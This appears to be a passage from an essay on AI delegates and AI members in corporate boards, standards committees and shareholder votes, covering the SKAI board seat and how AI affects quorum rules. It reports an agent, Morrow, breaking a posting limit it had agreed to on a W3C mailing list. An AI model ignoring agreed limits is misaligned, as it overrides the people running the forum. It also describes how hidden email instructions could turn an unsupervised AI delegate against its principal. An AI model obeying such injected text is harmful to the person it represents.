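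In practice, majorities of models have done little better than one good model, and sometimes worse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of its questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4 percent of the time, so on about 14 percent of the questions the vote went against a model that was right. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent.

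Requiring a mix of suppliers would help less than one might expect. The three most closely correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated of all. When he kept only the best model from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 votes, less than the original nine models had been worth.

This does not justify counting four delegates as 1.2 votes in the minutes. The formula measures how much independent information a group provides, but members have votes because they are members. Two people who have agreed on everything for twenty years still get a vote each, and so should two members who gave their delegates fixed instructions to vote yes. A cap per model is easier to defend when delegates are free to decide how to vote.

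## Corporate boards

Company boards have less choice among these rules than most bodies because statutes often determine who may be a director. Delaware requires directors to be natural persons and bars them from voting by proxy, so a Delaware board's ordinary quorum already consists of humans.

These rules keep AI delegates from voting on Delaware boards, but some places have looser laws, and a company might appoint an AI despite the law. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund has had an AI member on its board since 2025, which appears to conflict with a statute much like Delaware's.

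### Directors that are not human

Some jurisdictions let one company be a director of another. *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025) gives the example of the Astana International Financial Centre, a financial district in Kazakhstan's capital with its own company law. A company normally acts through people, so a human still takes part in board meetings on its behalf.

A draft Delaware bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026), would weaken that assumption by creating the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, which an AI agent manages without a board. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) made the public case for it in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, which worked with the state on the proposal.

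Each AIC would have exactly one owner, either a human or a Delaware company or trust. No human would have to take part in its ordinary operation. The owner would run the business only if the AIC lost its AI manager, and would have 30 days to designate a new one.

For accountability, the bill instead requires the owner to keep the AIC's capital above a level that the Secretary of State sets. In return, the owner is generally not liable for what the AIC does, with exceptions such as using it for fraud or knowingly letting it work outside its stated purpose.

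The bill sets stricter rules for the committee that would supervise these companies. A quorum is six of its ten voting members, and any official action needs six votes, however many members attend. Four of the ten, including the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, serve because of the offices they hold and may send a stand-in with full rights. The stand-in must be an "individual", which the bill's chapter on AICs defines as a living human being.

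If the bill became law, an AIC could in principle become a director wherever companies may be directors, and its AI manager would decide how it votes. A statute that requires directors to be natural persons would prevent this, but one that requires only "persons" might not.

In July 2025 state senator Stephanie Hansen said the programme would test AI agents "in corporate governance", according to Delaware News (2025). The draft leaves the boards of ordinary corporations alone, however. Work on the proposal was still under way in late October 2026, according to Heminway (2026), in *Bots as Corporate Directors?*

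### SKAI's seat at Samruk-Kazyna

Samruk-Kazyna, a Kazakh fund wholly owned by the government, holds $96 billion in assets, including the national railway and an oil and gas company. The Prime Minister chairs its board. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, the board's AI member, SKAI, joined on September 26, 2025, the day after a human member, Kanat Sharlapayev, left. The fund notified the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange that its shareholder had elected SKAI as an independent director.

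Samruk-Kazyna's public announcement, *First in the Region* (October 2, 2025), called SKAI a "digital independent member" with voting rights. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and has access to the board's decisions since 2008. Nurlan Zhakupov, then the fund's chief executive, called it "a quantum leap" in which technology and people were starting to make decisions together.

SKAI first took part in a meeting on October 17. Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) describes the board reviewing nine months of results. SKAI presented figures on purchases from Kazakh producers, which had risen by 75 percent to 721 billion tenge. According to Birchall, Zhakupov said SKAI "voted on all the items". The fund's account gives no vote counts and no sign that SKAI's vote changed a result. Most of the business it describes was hearing reports and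 giving instructions to management.

SKAI's independence is also doubtful. An independent director is supposed to check management from outside, but SKAI runs on the computers of Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio. The fund is also developing a family of staff assistants under the name SKAI, including one for procurement, the subject on which SKAI reported to the board. The fund may have reconsidered SKAI's status. Its later description of the board counts four independent directors, all of them people, and lists SKAI simply as a member.

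### The dispute over the law

Article 54(1) of Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons to be directors. When an association of minority shareholders questioned SKAI's appointment, the fund cited article 8(1) of a separate law on the fund, under which the board consists of a chairperson and members elected by the sole shareholder. It did not argue that SKAI was a natural person. On this view, the government, as sole shareholder, can elect any member it chooses, human or not.

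Ospanov, writing for the Kazakh law firm Unicase, argues convincingly that the ordinary company law applies to the fund unless the special law provides otherwise, and that article 8(1) covers only who elects the directors, not who is eligible. If article 8(1) replaced the eligibility rules, the government could also appoint a company to the board, which Kazakh law does not otherwise allow. The fund further weakens its defence in its own description of the board, where it bases the selection criteria for directors on the same joint-stock company law.

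Kazakhstan's financial regulator also considers the appointment a breach of national law, according to Birchall. SKAI nevertheless kept its seat, and the company described SKAI's membership as a pilot in a 2026 filing. Article 54(1), as Ospanov quotes it, has no exception for trials, so that description does not answer the legal objection.

SKAI has since lost its main advocate, Zhakupov. Kazakhstan's National Security Committee announced on November 12, 2026 that it had detained him and others on suspicion of a corruption-related offence, according to *Kazakh PM Assures Samruk Kazyna Will Meet Obligations Despite Corruption Probe* (Satubaldina, 2026). The report does not connect the case with SKAI.

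On December 1 the government appointed Zhenis Kassymbek, a former mayor of Astana, to run the fund. Omirgazy (2026), in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, reports that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev criticised ineffective boards of directors the same day and ordered a package of reforms within a month. As of early December, nobody appears to have announced whether SKAI will keep its seat.

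### How many people the fund's board needs

SKAI is an AI member, not a delegate, so there is no absent person who could attend in its place. Whether its seat counts toward a quorum can still change how many people must attend. At the end of 2025, the fund's board consisted of seven people and SKAI. If the fund follows the common rule that a quorum is a majority of seats, the quorum is five if SKAI's seat is included in the total and four if it is not.

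The board was smaller at SKAI's first meeting. SKAI was the seventh member, according to Asia-Plus' *Kazakhstan introduces AI network as member of Samruk-Kazyna Board of Directors*, so there were only six people. The number of people needed for a quorum would have been:

| Treatment of SKAI | October 2025 (six people) | End of 2025 (seven people) |
|---|---|---|
| Seat left out of the total | 4 | 4 |
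| Seat in the total, but SKAI never counts as present | 4 | 5 |
| Seat in the total, and SKAI counts as present | 3 | 4 |

If the board has an even number of people, counting SKAI as present lets a meeting go ahead with one fewer person. If the number is odd, counting SKAI's seat but not counting it as present means the meeting needs one more person. The fund's board went from six people to seven in December 2025, back to six in March 2026 and to seven again in April. Each change would have altered the effect of counting SKAI, even with no change to the rules. A board with an AI member can avoid this by stating its quorum as a number of people.

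SKAI's vote has a similar effect on results. If all six people had attended in October and split evenly, SKAI would have decided the motion. On the board of seven people, it could turn a vote of 4 to 3 in favour into a tie, which normally defeats the motion. Requiring motions to also win a majority of the people's votes would prevent SKAI from carrying a motion when the people split evenly, but it could still block one that most of them supported.

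### Voting without a meeting

Kazakh boards can also decide by absentee voting, in which directors return ballots instead of meeting. Enough ballots must arrive on time to make a quorum. Ospanov asks how SKAI would take part, whether someone else would sign its ballot, and whether SKAI would be left out of the count.

Suppose the eight-member board votes this way on a bond issue, with a quorum of five. Four people return their ballots, and a staff member signs one for SKAI. The board has a quorum only if SKAI's ballot counts. Otherwise, it has made no decision, and the fund may be about to sell bonds without authority.

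The signature causes a further problem, because article 54(1) also forbids directors to delegate their functions. Here a person would be acting for an AI, rather than an AI for an absent person. Ospanov suggests that this could count as delegation, as could uploading SKAI's papers or configuring it for a meeting. The argument is strongest for the ballot, because human directors also rely on staff to prepare their papers but sign their own votes. If a staff member could choose what to write on SKAI's ballot, she would in effect have an unauthorized vote on the board.

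He advises investors to seek written promises of compensation in case a procedural defect invalidates a decision that SKAI took part in. The fund could remove most of this risk by excluding SKAI's ballot from absentee votes and requiring enough human ballots without it.

### Artificial fiduciaries

The legal scholar Zhaoyi Li has made the fullest case for changing the law to allow AI directors. As Heminway describes it, Li's 2024 article *Artificial Fiduciaries* proposes that AI board members serve as independent directors. A fiduciary is someone legally required to act in another's interest, as directors must for their company. Li argues that AI directors could reduce common weaknesses of human boards, such as directors who serve their own interests or are not truly independent.

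Under one proposal, AI directors would be a minority on the board, with a status somewhere between that of a human director and a tool. Statutes would have to drop the requirement that directors be natural persons, and should instead require a certain number of human directors. They would also set term limits and voting rights for AI directors and let shareholders sue those directors.

A minimum number of human board members does not guarantee a human majority at meetings. Suppose a nine-seat board has six people and three AI members, and the AI members attend every time. With a quorum of five, only two people need to attend, and the AI members can outvote them 3 to 2. Such a board would also need an attendance rule. Requiring at least four people at every meeting would keep the AI members in the minority.

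Li also responds to several objections, including concerns about biased training data, opaque reasoning and human directors who defer too much to the AI. She wants the people who build and train an AI director to be impartial. That is difficult when the company supplies its own system, as with SKAI.

Shareholders would gain little from suing an AI director unless someone had to pay damages. The Delaware bill requires capital to back an AI manager, and a statute on AI directors could require insurance or make the supplier liable.

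Heminway, a law professor, is not persuaded enough to recommend an AI colleague to the boards she sits on or advises. She thinks too many questions remain open, but she also asks how much Li's proposal differs from what directors do now, which is rely on public AI tools not adapted for boards.

An AI tool that advises directors differs in law from an AI board member, because a director can reject the tool's advice before voting, while the AI member's vote counts unless the rules exclude it. In practice, the difference could be small if all the directors rely on the same AI summary, even though the minutes will show only human votes.

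### Directors who rely on AI

Australia's Federal Court commented on that kind of reliance in *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), a case the country's company regulator brought over the casino company Star Entertainment. The court accepted that directors commonly use AI to get through board papers, but it objected to the "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer-generated summaries without an agreed policy, according to *AI in the boardroom* (Neely, 2026). The court added that technology may help a director understand the papers but cannot replace the director's judgement. OnBoard's survey suggests that relying on AI without an agreed policy is common.

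Neely also describes *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*, in which two directors who also owned shares consulted ChatGPT instead of a lawyer about forcing out a third. Its advice treated him as an underperforming employee and relied on a clause that was not in the company's constitution. The judge found that the two had acted oppressively, a legal term for treating a fellow shareholder unfairly.

Neither case involved an AI delegate, and Neely acknowledges that neither makes a board liable merely for using a summary tool. Both still count against letting a delegate vote, because if a director must be able to show her own judgement after reading an AI summary, she will find that much harder after an agent has attended and voted for her. Neely suggests that a stranger reading the minutes should be able to distinguish the AI's analysis from the directors' own reasoning. This is a good test for boards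 that use AI in any role, although minutes can also describe reasoning that never took place.

### What a board can adopt today

A Delaware corporation cannot let an AI delegate vote or count toward the quorum, whatever its bylaws provide. It can raise its quorum if it wants more people at each meeting. It can also admit AI observers, including an absent director's agent. The agent could ask the director's written questions and take notes for her, but the minutes would record her as absent. The board should agree to this beforehand because the agent will hear confidential discussions.

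Delaware boards should be careful about using AI to settle ties. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a firm that administers board meetings, told Birchall that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate. Asking the AI for another analysis is fine if the directors then vote again. A standing rule to follow the AI's recommendation would be much riskier, because it resembles the arbitration agreement that the court struck down in *Abercrombie v. Davies*.

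Some nonprofits have more freedom to use AI delegates. In Texas, for example, a nonprofit's bylaws can let directors vote by proxy. The cautious approach there is for a director to name a person as proxyholder, who receives the AI's recommendation and casts the vote.

Limited liability companies (LLCs) usually have even more freedom, because their owners settle most management questions in an operating agreement and need not have a board. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez recall that Nay argued in 2023 that the laws of several states do not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. According to Government Technology, Patibanda-Sanchez has said that an AI probably could not start an LLC, because the process has various "human touches" built in.

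An LLC that tries AI delegates should make sure people can act without them, because the lack of a clear prohibition gives less assurance than permission would. For example, its operating agreement could let each manager send a delegate but require at least two managers to attend themselves, and let only the managers who attend decide on contracts above $25,000.

An advisory board is the easiest place to start, because it makes no decisions for the company and the directors remain free to reject its advice. A company could adopt a rule like this one:

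> A member may send an AI delegate, which may speak and vote. The board may make a recommendation only if at least three members attend in person or by live video. Each recommendation must list the votes of attending members and AI delegates separately.

If the nine-member committee from the earlier example were an advisory board with this rule, its three people and four delegates could still vote on the $40,000 office lease. The directors would learn that the lease had passed 4 to 3, with all four delegates in favor and all three people opposed, and could ask the three people why before deciding.

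## Standards committees

Standards committees, which write technical specifications, make decisions in different ways, so AI delegates would cause different problems in each. Some committees deliberately avoid voting. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the protocols that computers use to communicate over the internet, has no formal members, so it could not apply a quorum of half its members. IEEE 802, the family of committees behind Ethernet and Wi-Fi, gives votes to people who attend its meetings often enough. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), countries vote through their national standards bodies.

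### Rough consensus at the IETF

IETF working groups look for "rough consensus" instead of a majority, because a protocol that jams the network will do so however many people voted for it. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) describes the method. The chair asks what is wrong with a proposal, and the group either changes it or explains why the problem does not justify a change. Once the group has properly considered every objection, the chair can declare rough consensus even if some objectors remain unhappy, though they can appeal. In meetings, chairs sometimes ask each side to hum, partly so that nobody mistakes the result for a vote.

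In one of Resnick's examples, 100 people reply that a document is ready, but a few others have pointed out that the protocol has no way to slow down when the network is congested. The group does not have consensus because nobody has answered that objection.

In another example, a handful of experts settle on a well-tested algorithm. One of them prefers his own and gets 100 people, mostly colleagues who have never taken part before, to email the group in support of it. The chair asks each of them for new information, and none replies. The chair may then declare rough consensus for the well-tested algorithm despite the 100 emails.

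The IETF's defence against recruited voters works because the recruits have no arguments to make. A hundred AI delegates would all reply, probably at length and with technical points that someone has to check. At 15 minutes per reply, that would take 25 hours of the chair's time. Extra votes count for almost nothing under the IETF's method, but one unanswered objection can hold up a document, so anyone who can produce extra arguments has a lot of power.

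AI delegates can also outlast people because they don't get tired of arguing. Resnick warns chairs that someone who says "Forget it, do what you want" has given up rather than agreed, and that the objection still needs an answer. This warning matters more when the person is arguing with an AI delegate.

*Working Group Guidelines* (Bradner, 1998), which sets out the IETF's working procedures, tells chairs that message volume is a poor guide to consensus, because one or two people may be writing most of the messages. Chairs can reject or defer a contribution that repeats a settled point, raises a minor one or falls outside the group's scope. As a last resort, after warnings, the IETF can block someone from posting to a mailing list, though not from reading it.

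Bradner's guidelines give more weight to numbers than Resnick does. They say that 51 percent of a group is not rough consensus and that 99 percent is better than rough. Resnick denies that a percentage can settle the matter, but his document is informational and changes no procedure. The guidelines also say that if 100 people attended a meeting and only a few on the mailing list disagree with its consensus, the chair should treat that consensus as verified. If 60 of the 100 were AI delegates running on one model, their agreement would be much weaker evidence than it appeared.

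A draft replacement, *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Salz, 2026), drops the percentages but keeps the example of the meeting. It describes IETF participants as individual contributors, not formal representatives of organisations. This suggests that participants are supposed to speak for themselves, though it doesn't rule out an agent representing an individual.

The draft also comes close to setting a human minimum. It says a new working group typically needs four or five active people in management roles, plus one or two dozen who will attend meetings and contribute on the mailing list. Interest must be broad enough that the group does not look like a single vendor's project. These criteria are for starting a group, so they would not stop agents from filling its later meetings.

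IETF participants also need delegates less than most committee members do. If a meeting decides something that the mailing list has not discussed, the group must review the decision on the list. At a July 2026 session on protocols for communication between AI agents, the chairs took a show of hands. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) marked it as not binding until the list confirmed it. Someone who missed the session could still read the thread and object in her own words.

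### The agent on the W3C mailing list

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, has already had to deal with an AI agent that posted too much. In spring 2026 the agent, called Morrow, was contributing to the mailing list of W3C's Credentials Community Group, which works on digital credentials. Morrow was not an AI delegate, because it posted under its own name and did not claim to speak for any participant.

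On April 3, Sporny (2026), a member of the group, asked Morrow to post at most once a week and keep to two paragraphs, because nobody could review its contributions as fast as it sent them. The agent broke its commitment within hours. Morrow (2026), in *Participation of Autonomous Agent Morrow in CCG list*, explained that it had understood the limit as applying to each thread, not to the whole list. It accepted a limit of one post a week across all threads and agreed to stop using first-person pronouns.

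The next morning Sporny asked the chairs for a ban, writing that Morrow was drowning out the human participants. On April 5 another message from the agent began "Hello all, I'm Morrow". Andrieu asked in reply whom the members needed to convince to have it removed (Andrieu, 2026).

Morrow had disclosed that it was an AI, so disclosure alone did not solve the problem. The limit on posts failed too, because it relied on the agent to restrain itself. A mail server that accepted one message a week from each agent would have worked better.

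On April 8 the chairs responded. Alkhraishi (2026), writing for them, said that the group already had a rule blocking bots from the mailing list and would keep it. The full message, which Herman (2026) quotes in a reply, asked members to choose an interim rule for work on specifications until W3C finished its own. The chairs suggested three:

- no language models or agents at all
- both, if members disclose them and a person reviews and approves the output
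- language models but no autonomous agents, again with a person approving the output

The chairs complained mainly about noise, asking why the community should spend time reading something that nobody had spent time writing. But they acknowledged that language models help members who struggle with English.

Daniel Hardman, whose message Herman also quotes, was more concerned about accountability. He objected to an agent taking part in its own name while the person behind it stayed hidden, which he considered quite different from a known participant using a language model for help. An AI delegate with a named principal would address part of his objection but not the chairs', because a delegate can be as verbose as Morrow.

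Quin (2026) raised the legal problem that a bot cannot sign the patent agreements standards bodies ask participants to sign. These agreements are meant to stop anyone from helping to write a standard and later demanding payment from everyone who uses it. Quin suggested that anyone who sends a bot must also be a participating member, and that a bot sent by nobody should not be able to read the mailing list or post to it. This is only a suggestion in an email, but it comes closer to a rule for AI delegates than anything W3C or the IETF has published.

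### Policies on AI contributions and note-takers

The W3C Advisory Board's *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work* (2026), published on March 24, lets individuals choose whether to use AI and makes each person responsible for their own output. It warns that automated writing could burden other participants with longer and less meaningful text. The board endorsed the document, but W3C and its members did not. According to W3C's *Advisory Board publishes Position Statement on AI in Standards Work*, the document was the board's first public position statement, and the board was still asking for feedback.

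W3C has a much firmer rule about transcripts. *Automated Transcripts* requires the chair to ask everyone present before turning on automatic transcription, and one refusal prevents it. The chair must also explain who will have access, what the transcript is for and how long it will be kept. Nobody may save the transcript or share it with anyone who was not at the meeting. W3C discourages using automatic transcripts for minutes because they are not accurate enough.

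This rule does not mention AI delegates, but it would probably keep many of them out of W3C calls. A delegate usually has to turn speech into text, and it breaks the rule if it sends the transcript to its principal, who is by definition absent. The wording might allow a summary, but W3C wants people to be able to speak off the record, and a summary could prevent that as easily as a transcript.

The IETF has drafts and arguments about AI use but no general policy. In February 2026, in the thread *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups*, one participant asked whether the IETF had general guidelines on using language models constructively, and another thought it did not. Bob Hinden liked the idea of requiring people to disclose when AI tools had written a draft, though probably not when they had written an email. John Levine expected the people with the worst AI-written drafts to lie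 about it, for instance because their employer pays them a bonus for each published document.

*Guidelines for Assignment of RFC Authorship* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes authorship rules for RFCs, the IETF's published documents. An AI tool "must not be credited as an author", and the human authors and editors remain entirely responsible for anything it generates. The June version left open whether authors should have to disclose that AI created a substantial part of a document.

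*Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026) is the fullest discussion, and it sets out the views of two people who started out disagreeing. Chong Feng, who is not a native English speaker, had used AI to help express his ideas on an IETF list, and Stephen Farrell recognised the style and stopped engaging. Feng reads the original messages, forms his own position, has an AI draft the English, and checks that the draft says what he meant before sending it himself. Farrell objects that readers cannot see any of this, so they cannot know whether they are talking to the person or the tool.

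He also noticed that people using AI tools rarely ask others what they mean. The tool seems to pick an interpretation and carry on as if it were certain. This is a serious fault in a process that depends on understanding objections, and it would be worse in an AI delegate whose principal never reads the thread.

Farrell and Feng tentatively recommend that people form a position before using AI, check that the output still expresses it, and be open about how they work. An AI delegate free to decide could not meet the first recommendation. They recommend more firmly that the IETF write guidelines. They also point out that someone could hide instructions to AI tools in a part of an email that the mailing list's archive might not display. An AI delegate that read the list and replied unsupervised might then argue for its principal's opponents.

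None of these documents covers an agent that attends or votes for a particular participant.

### Votes earned by attendance

Some standards bodies, such as IEEE 802, grant votes to people who attend enough meetings. Attendance shows that a voter has followed the work. It also makes packing a committee expensive, because a company that wants 20 more votes has to send 20 people to several meetings. If AI delegates could earn attendance credit, the company could register 20 employees, send 20 agents in their place, and get votes for employees who had never discussed the specification.

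Delegates could also make it harder for a group to act. Suppose a group has 100 voters, needs half of them for a quorum and usually gets 60. Another 40 people who stopped attending would normally have lost their votes, but they keep them by sending delegates. The group now has 140 voters and needs 70 for a quorum. If the delegates earn attendance credit but don't count toward the quorum, the usual 60 people are too few to do business.

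### National votes and individual experts

AI delegates are easier to accommodate in national votes at ISO or IEC, because each national body settles its position at home and software could simply deliver the vote. The risk is in the national committee that settles the position. If all its members sent AI agents, the country would still cast one vote, and other countries could not tell that no person had considered the question.

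Experts nominated by the national bodies do much of the technical drafting. An expert on electrical insulation is chosen for what she knows, including failures she has seen that nobody has written up. An agent sent in her place can repeat her notes, but when a colleague from another country describes a new kind of failure, it can answer only from its model's general knowledge. If experts from eight countries send agents that run on the same model, the group gets much the same general knowledge from all eight.

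### Balance between interests

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits organisations that write American standards, requires them to balance interest categories such as producers and users, so that no one category dominates. AI delegates could upset this balance even if the membership stayed the same.

Suppose a 12-member committee has four producers, four users and four members with a general interest, and allows no category more than a third of the seats. One producer, two users and three general-interest members send AI delegates that run on the same model and are free to make their own decisions. The committee is still balanced if its members are classified by interest. If it instead counts the six AI delegates as one category, they hold half the seats, and only four of them may vote.

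The limit is tighter if it applies to votes cast instead of seats. If six people and three delegates vote, the delegates cast exactly a third of the votes. A fourth delegate would raise their share to 40 percent.

However, moving delegates into their own category creates a loophole. A producer who sent a delegate would no longer count as a producer, so a fifth producer could join, and producers would hold five of 13 seats. Members should keep their original category, and the committee should apply the limit on each model as a separate rule.

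The company that runs the delegates may also have an interest in the standard. If the committee is writing a standard for AI products and one of its four producers supplies all six delegates, that company's model represents five members who are not producers. Counting those five as producers would give producers nine of the 12 seats. The simplest solution is to bar members from using a delegate supplied by a company with a stake in the standard.

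### A human minimum for each design

A head count would be pointless for the IETF, but a working group could require a named person to endorse each objection from an AI delegate, explain it in their own words and answer the chair's questions before it counts. An opponent could still generate 100 objections, but would have to spend at least as much time defending them as the chair spent considering them.

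This could exclude a real flaw that an agent found and nobody took up. Resnick tells chairs to deal with a substantive issue even if the person who raised it has disappeared, and an error in a protocol is just as serious when software finds it. The rule should therefore let any participant, including the chair, adopt an objection. Following Quin's suggestion, whoever sends the agent should also be a participant who has accepted the patent rules.

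Groups like those in IEEE 802 should give attendance credit only for sessions members attend personally, and let voting rights lapse as usual for members who send AI delegates instead. Where the rules allow remote attendance, the chair can check at random that members are present. A delegate could still take notes or pass on a written comment if the group agreed.

ISO and IEC committees could let an AI delegate deliver a national vote as long as a named person at the national body had approved it. The human quorum should apply to the national committee meeting that settles the country's position. Drafting groups need their own minimum, preferably a number of countries whose experts attend themselves instead of sending AI delegates. A group with experts from ten countries might require five. If experts from only three countries attended, the group could still discuss the draft but would leave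 disputed comments open until the next meeting.

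## Shareholder, member and token-holder votes

Most shareholders in a large company never meet one another, and neither do most members of a large cooperative. They vote online or by post, often before a formal meeting that few of them attend. A quorum in such a vote is only a minimum turnout.

AI delegates fit these votes better than they fit a board, but they can make a turnout quorum meaningless. Suppose a housing cooperative with 10,000 members needs 2,000 votes for a quorum on a merger. Only 600 members vote themselves, 180 for the merger and 420 against. Another 1,900 have AI delegates with standing authority, which cast 1,500 votes for and 400 against. The delegates' votes bring turnout above the quorum, and the merger passes by 1,680 to 820.

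The cooperative would have fallen 1,400 votes short of its quorum without the AI delegates. If there had been 100 more delegates, they could have made a quorum on their own, and the merger could have passed without any member reading the proposal.

### Shares that count when their owners do nothing

Companies already accept some votes that the shares' owner never considered. Many investors hold shares through a broker. If an investor sends no instructions, the broker may vote the shares on some matters, usually routine ones, but not on others. When the broker votes a share on one item but cannot vote it on another, the share is a "broker non-vote" on the second. ExxonMobil's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2026) sets the quorum at a majority of the outstanding shares and counts broker non-votes toward it.

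ExxonMobil's *Form 8-K* (2026) reports 479.6 million broker non-votes, or 11.6 percent of all shares, on most items at the company's May 2026 meeting. It reports none on approving the auditors, so brokers evidently voted those shares on that item without instructions from the owners. ExxonMobil did not need the uninstructed shares for its quorum. Shareholders or their proxies represented 87.8 percent of all shares, or about 76 percent without the uninstructed ones. A company whose investors vote only 45 percent of its shares would need its brokers to vote uninstructed shares to reach a majority quorum.

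Other shares at the same meeting also had default voting rules. If a shareholder signs a proxy card but leaves the choices blank, ExxonMobil votes her shares as its board recommends. If the owners of shares in the employees' savings plan give no directions, the plan's trustee votes those shares as it thinks best.

Broker non-votes count toward a quorum but not as votes on the motion, the reverse of the Texas rule for nonprofit directors, whose proxies may vote but do not count toward a quorum. A cooperative could treat AI delegates that have no instructions on a motion like broker non-votes, counting them as present but not letting them vote. If all 1,900 delegates lacked instructions on the merger, the cooperative would have its quorum and the merger would fail by 420 to 180. But then 600 of the 10,000 members would have decided the matter, which the quorum was supposed to prevent.

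Brokers now have less freedom than they once did to vote shares whose owners have given no instructions. Proskauer's *Corp Fin Allows Auto Voting for Retail Shareholders* describes this and falling turnout among individual investors as a difficulty for companies with many such investors.

### ExxonMobil's standing instruction

Individual investors own about 38 percent of ExxonMobil. They left 75 percent of their shares unvoted at the last annual meeting before the company changed its system, according to Jones Day's *ExxonMobil Announces First-of-its-Kind Retail Voting Program* (2025). The company responded by letting them give it a standing instruction to vote their shares with the board at every future meeting.

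Skadden notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had already asked for views on "client directed voting" in 2010. SEC rules generally stop a proxy from covering more than one meeting, so ExxonMobil asked the agency's staff for assurance about its retail voting program. On September 15, 2025, the staff replied that they would not recommend enforcement action. Arnold & Porter's *SEC Confirms No Enforcement Recommendation for the Exxon Mobil Retail Voting Program* (2025) lists the features the staff relied on, including that the program is limited to retail investors and that they can leave it.

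The programme works as follows:

- An investor can have her shares follow the board on everything, or on everything except contested director elections and certain transactions that need shareholder approval, as Seward & Kissel's *The Next Move in Retail Shareholder Voting* explains. The exceptions include some mergers.
- The instruction lasts until she withdraws it. BCLP's *SEC staff authorizes use of standing voting instructions by retail shareholders* reports the company's view that neither New Jersey, where it was incorporated, nor Delaware requires an expiry date if the instruction provides for a longer term.
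- She still receives the papers for each meeting. Once a year the company reminds her that she is enrolled and tells her how it voted her shares last time.
- She can override the instruction by voting herself. If she leaves the programme after the company has filed its final proxy statement for a meeting, her withdrawal takes effect only from the next meeting, so she has to cast a vote to change the result for this one.

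By March 1, 2026, more than 100,000 shareholders together holding over 3 percent of the shares had enrolled in ExxonMobil's retail voting programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *NYC Pension Asks Exxon to Alter ‘Self-Interested’ Voting Program* (2026). JD Supra's *ExxonMobil Announces First-of-its-Kind Retail Voting Program* points out that similar programmes could help other companies reach a quorum, which may give them a further reason to copy Exxon's.

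Two pension funds sued over Exxon Mobil's automatic voting programme for retail shareholders. The first suit, the *City of Hollywood Complaint* (2025), objected that shareholders were giving the company their votes "in perpetuity". It also accused the board of seeking to "weaponize retail shareholder apathy" against investors who read the proxy materials and vote, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Exxon Mobil Shareholder Sues Board Over Automatic Voting Program* (2025). The second, filed on December 1, complained that shareholders could not give a standing instruction to vote against the board, according to Bloomberg Government's *Exxon Mobil Sued by Pension Over New Automatic Voting System* (2025). By late August 2026, a federal judge in New Jersey had sent a police pension fund's case to Texas because its connection with New Jersey was too weak, as Law360's *NJ Judge Sends Exxon Retail Voting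 Program Suit To Texas* reports. The transfer did not settle whether the programme is lawful.

On behalf of the city's police pension fund, New York City's Comptroller submitted a shareholder proposal to add options to the programme that did not follow the board's recommendations. The board called the proposal unworkable and illegal, and recommended voting against it. Enrolled shareholders therefore voted against it unless they overrode their instructions, although most of them had signed up before the proposal existed.

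Their votes did not decide the outcome. The proposal won 23.5 percent of the votes cast, and removing about 124 million opposing votes, equal to 3 percent of ExxonMobil's shares, would have raised its support only to 24.6 percent.

A much larger programme could decide such votes. In 2026, the owners of about 24 percent of ExxonMobil's shares did not vote on most items. If all of those shares were voted with the board and everyone else voted too, a proposal the board opposed would need about two thirds of the remaining votes to pass.

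An AI delegate could avoid the bias towards the board, because it could vote either way on each proposal. But an ExxonMobil investor knows what her instruction will do, while someone who tells an AI delegate to "vote for what I believe in" won't know how it interpreted that until she sees how it voted.

### AI representatives for fund investors

People who invest through mutual funds have even less say, because the fund's manager normally votes the shares. Some large managers now let investors choose a ready-made voting policy, such as one focused on environmental and social issues. In Vanguard's pilot, only 2 percent of eligible investors opted in. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* takes this as evidence that most investors will not make the effort, and proposes that a language model predict each investor's vote.

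The prediction function, *π*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *p*ₖ), takes what the model knows about investor *i*'s preferences, *x*ᵢ, and a proposal, *p*ₖ. Its output is the probability that she would support the proposal. The fund multiplies this by her share of the fund's money, *v*ᵢ, and adds up the results for all its investors:

estimated support = Σ *v*ᵢ *π*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *p*ₖ)

It can use the probabilities as they are, or first round each one to a yes (1) or a no (0). Suppose three investors own a fund, and a company in which it holds a million shares is voting on whether to publish a climate plan:

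| Investor | Share of the fund | Predicted chance of a yes | Contribution, unrounded | Contribution, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 0.55 | 0.3025 | 0.55 |
| B | 25% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| C | 20% | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.4325 | 0.55 |

Support is 43 percent without rounding and 55 percent with it, so a fund that votes with the majority of its investors would cast all one million shares against the plan in the first case and for it in the second. Rounding counts A as a firm supporter, even though the model's prediction for A is barely better than a guess. The fund could instead divide its shares in proportion to support, which would make the difference smaller, with 432,500 votes in favour without rounding and 550,000 with it. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* leaves these choices open, so a fund would need to make them before it sees any predictions.

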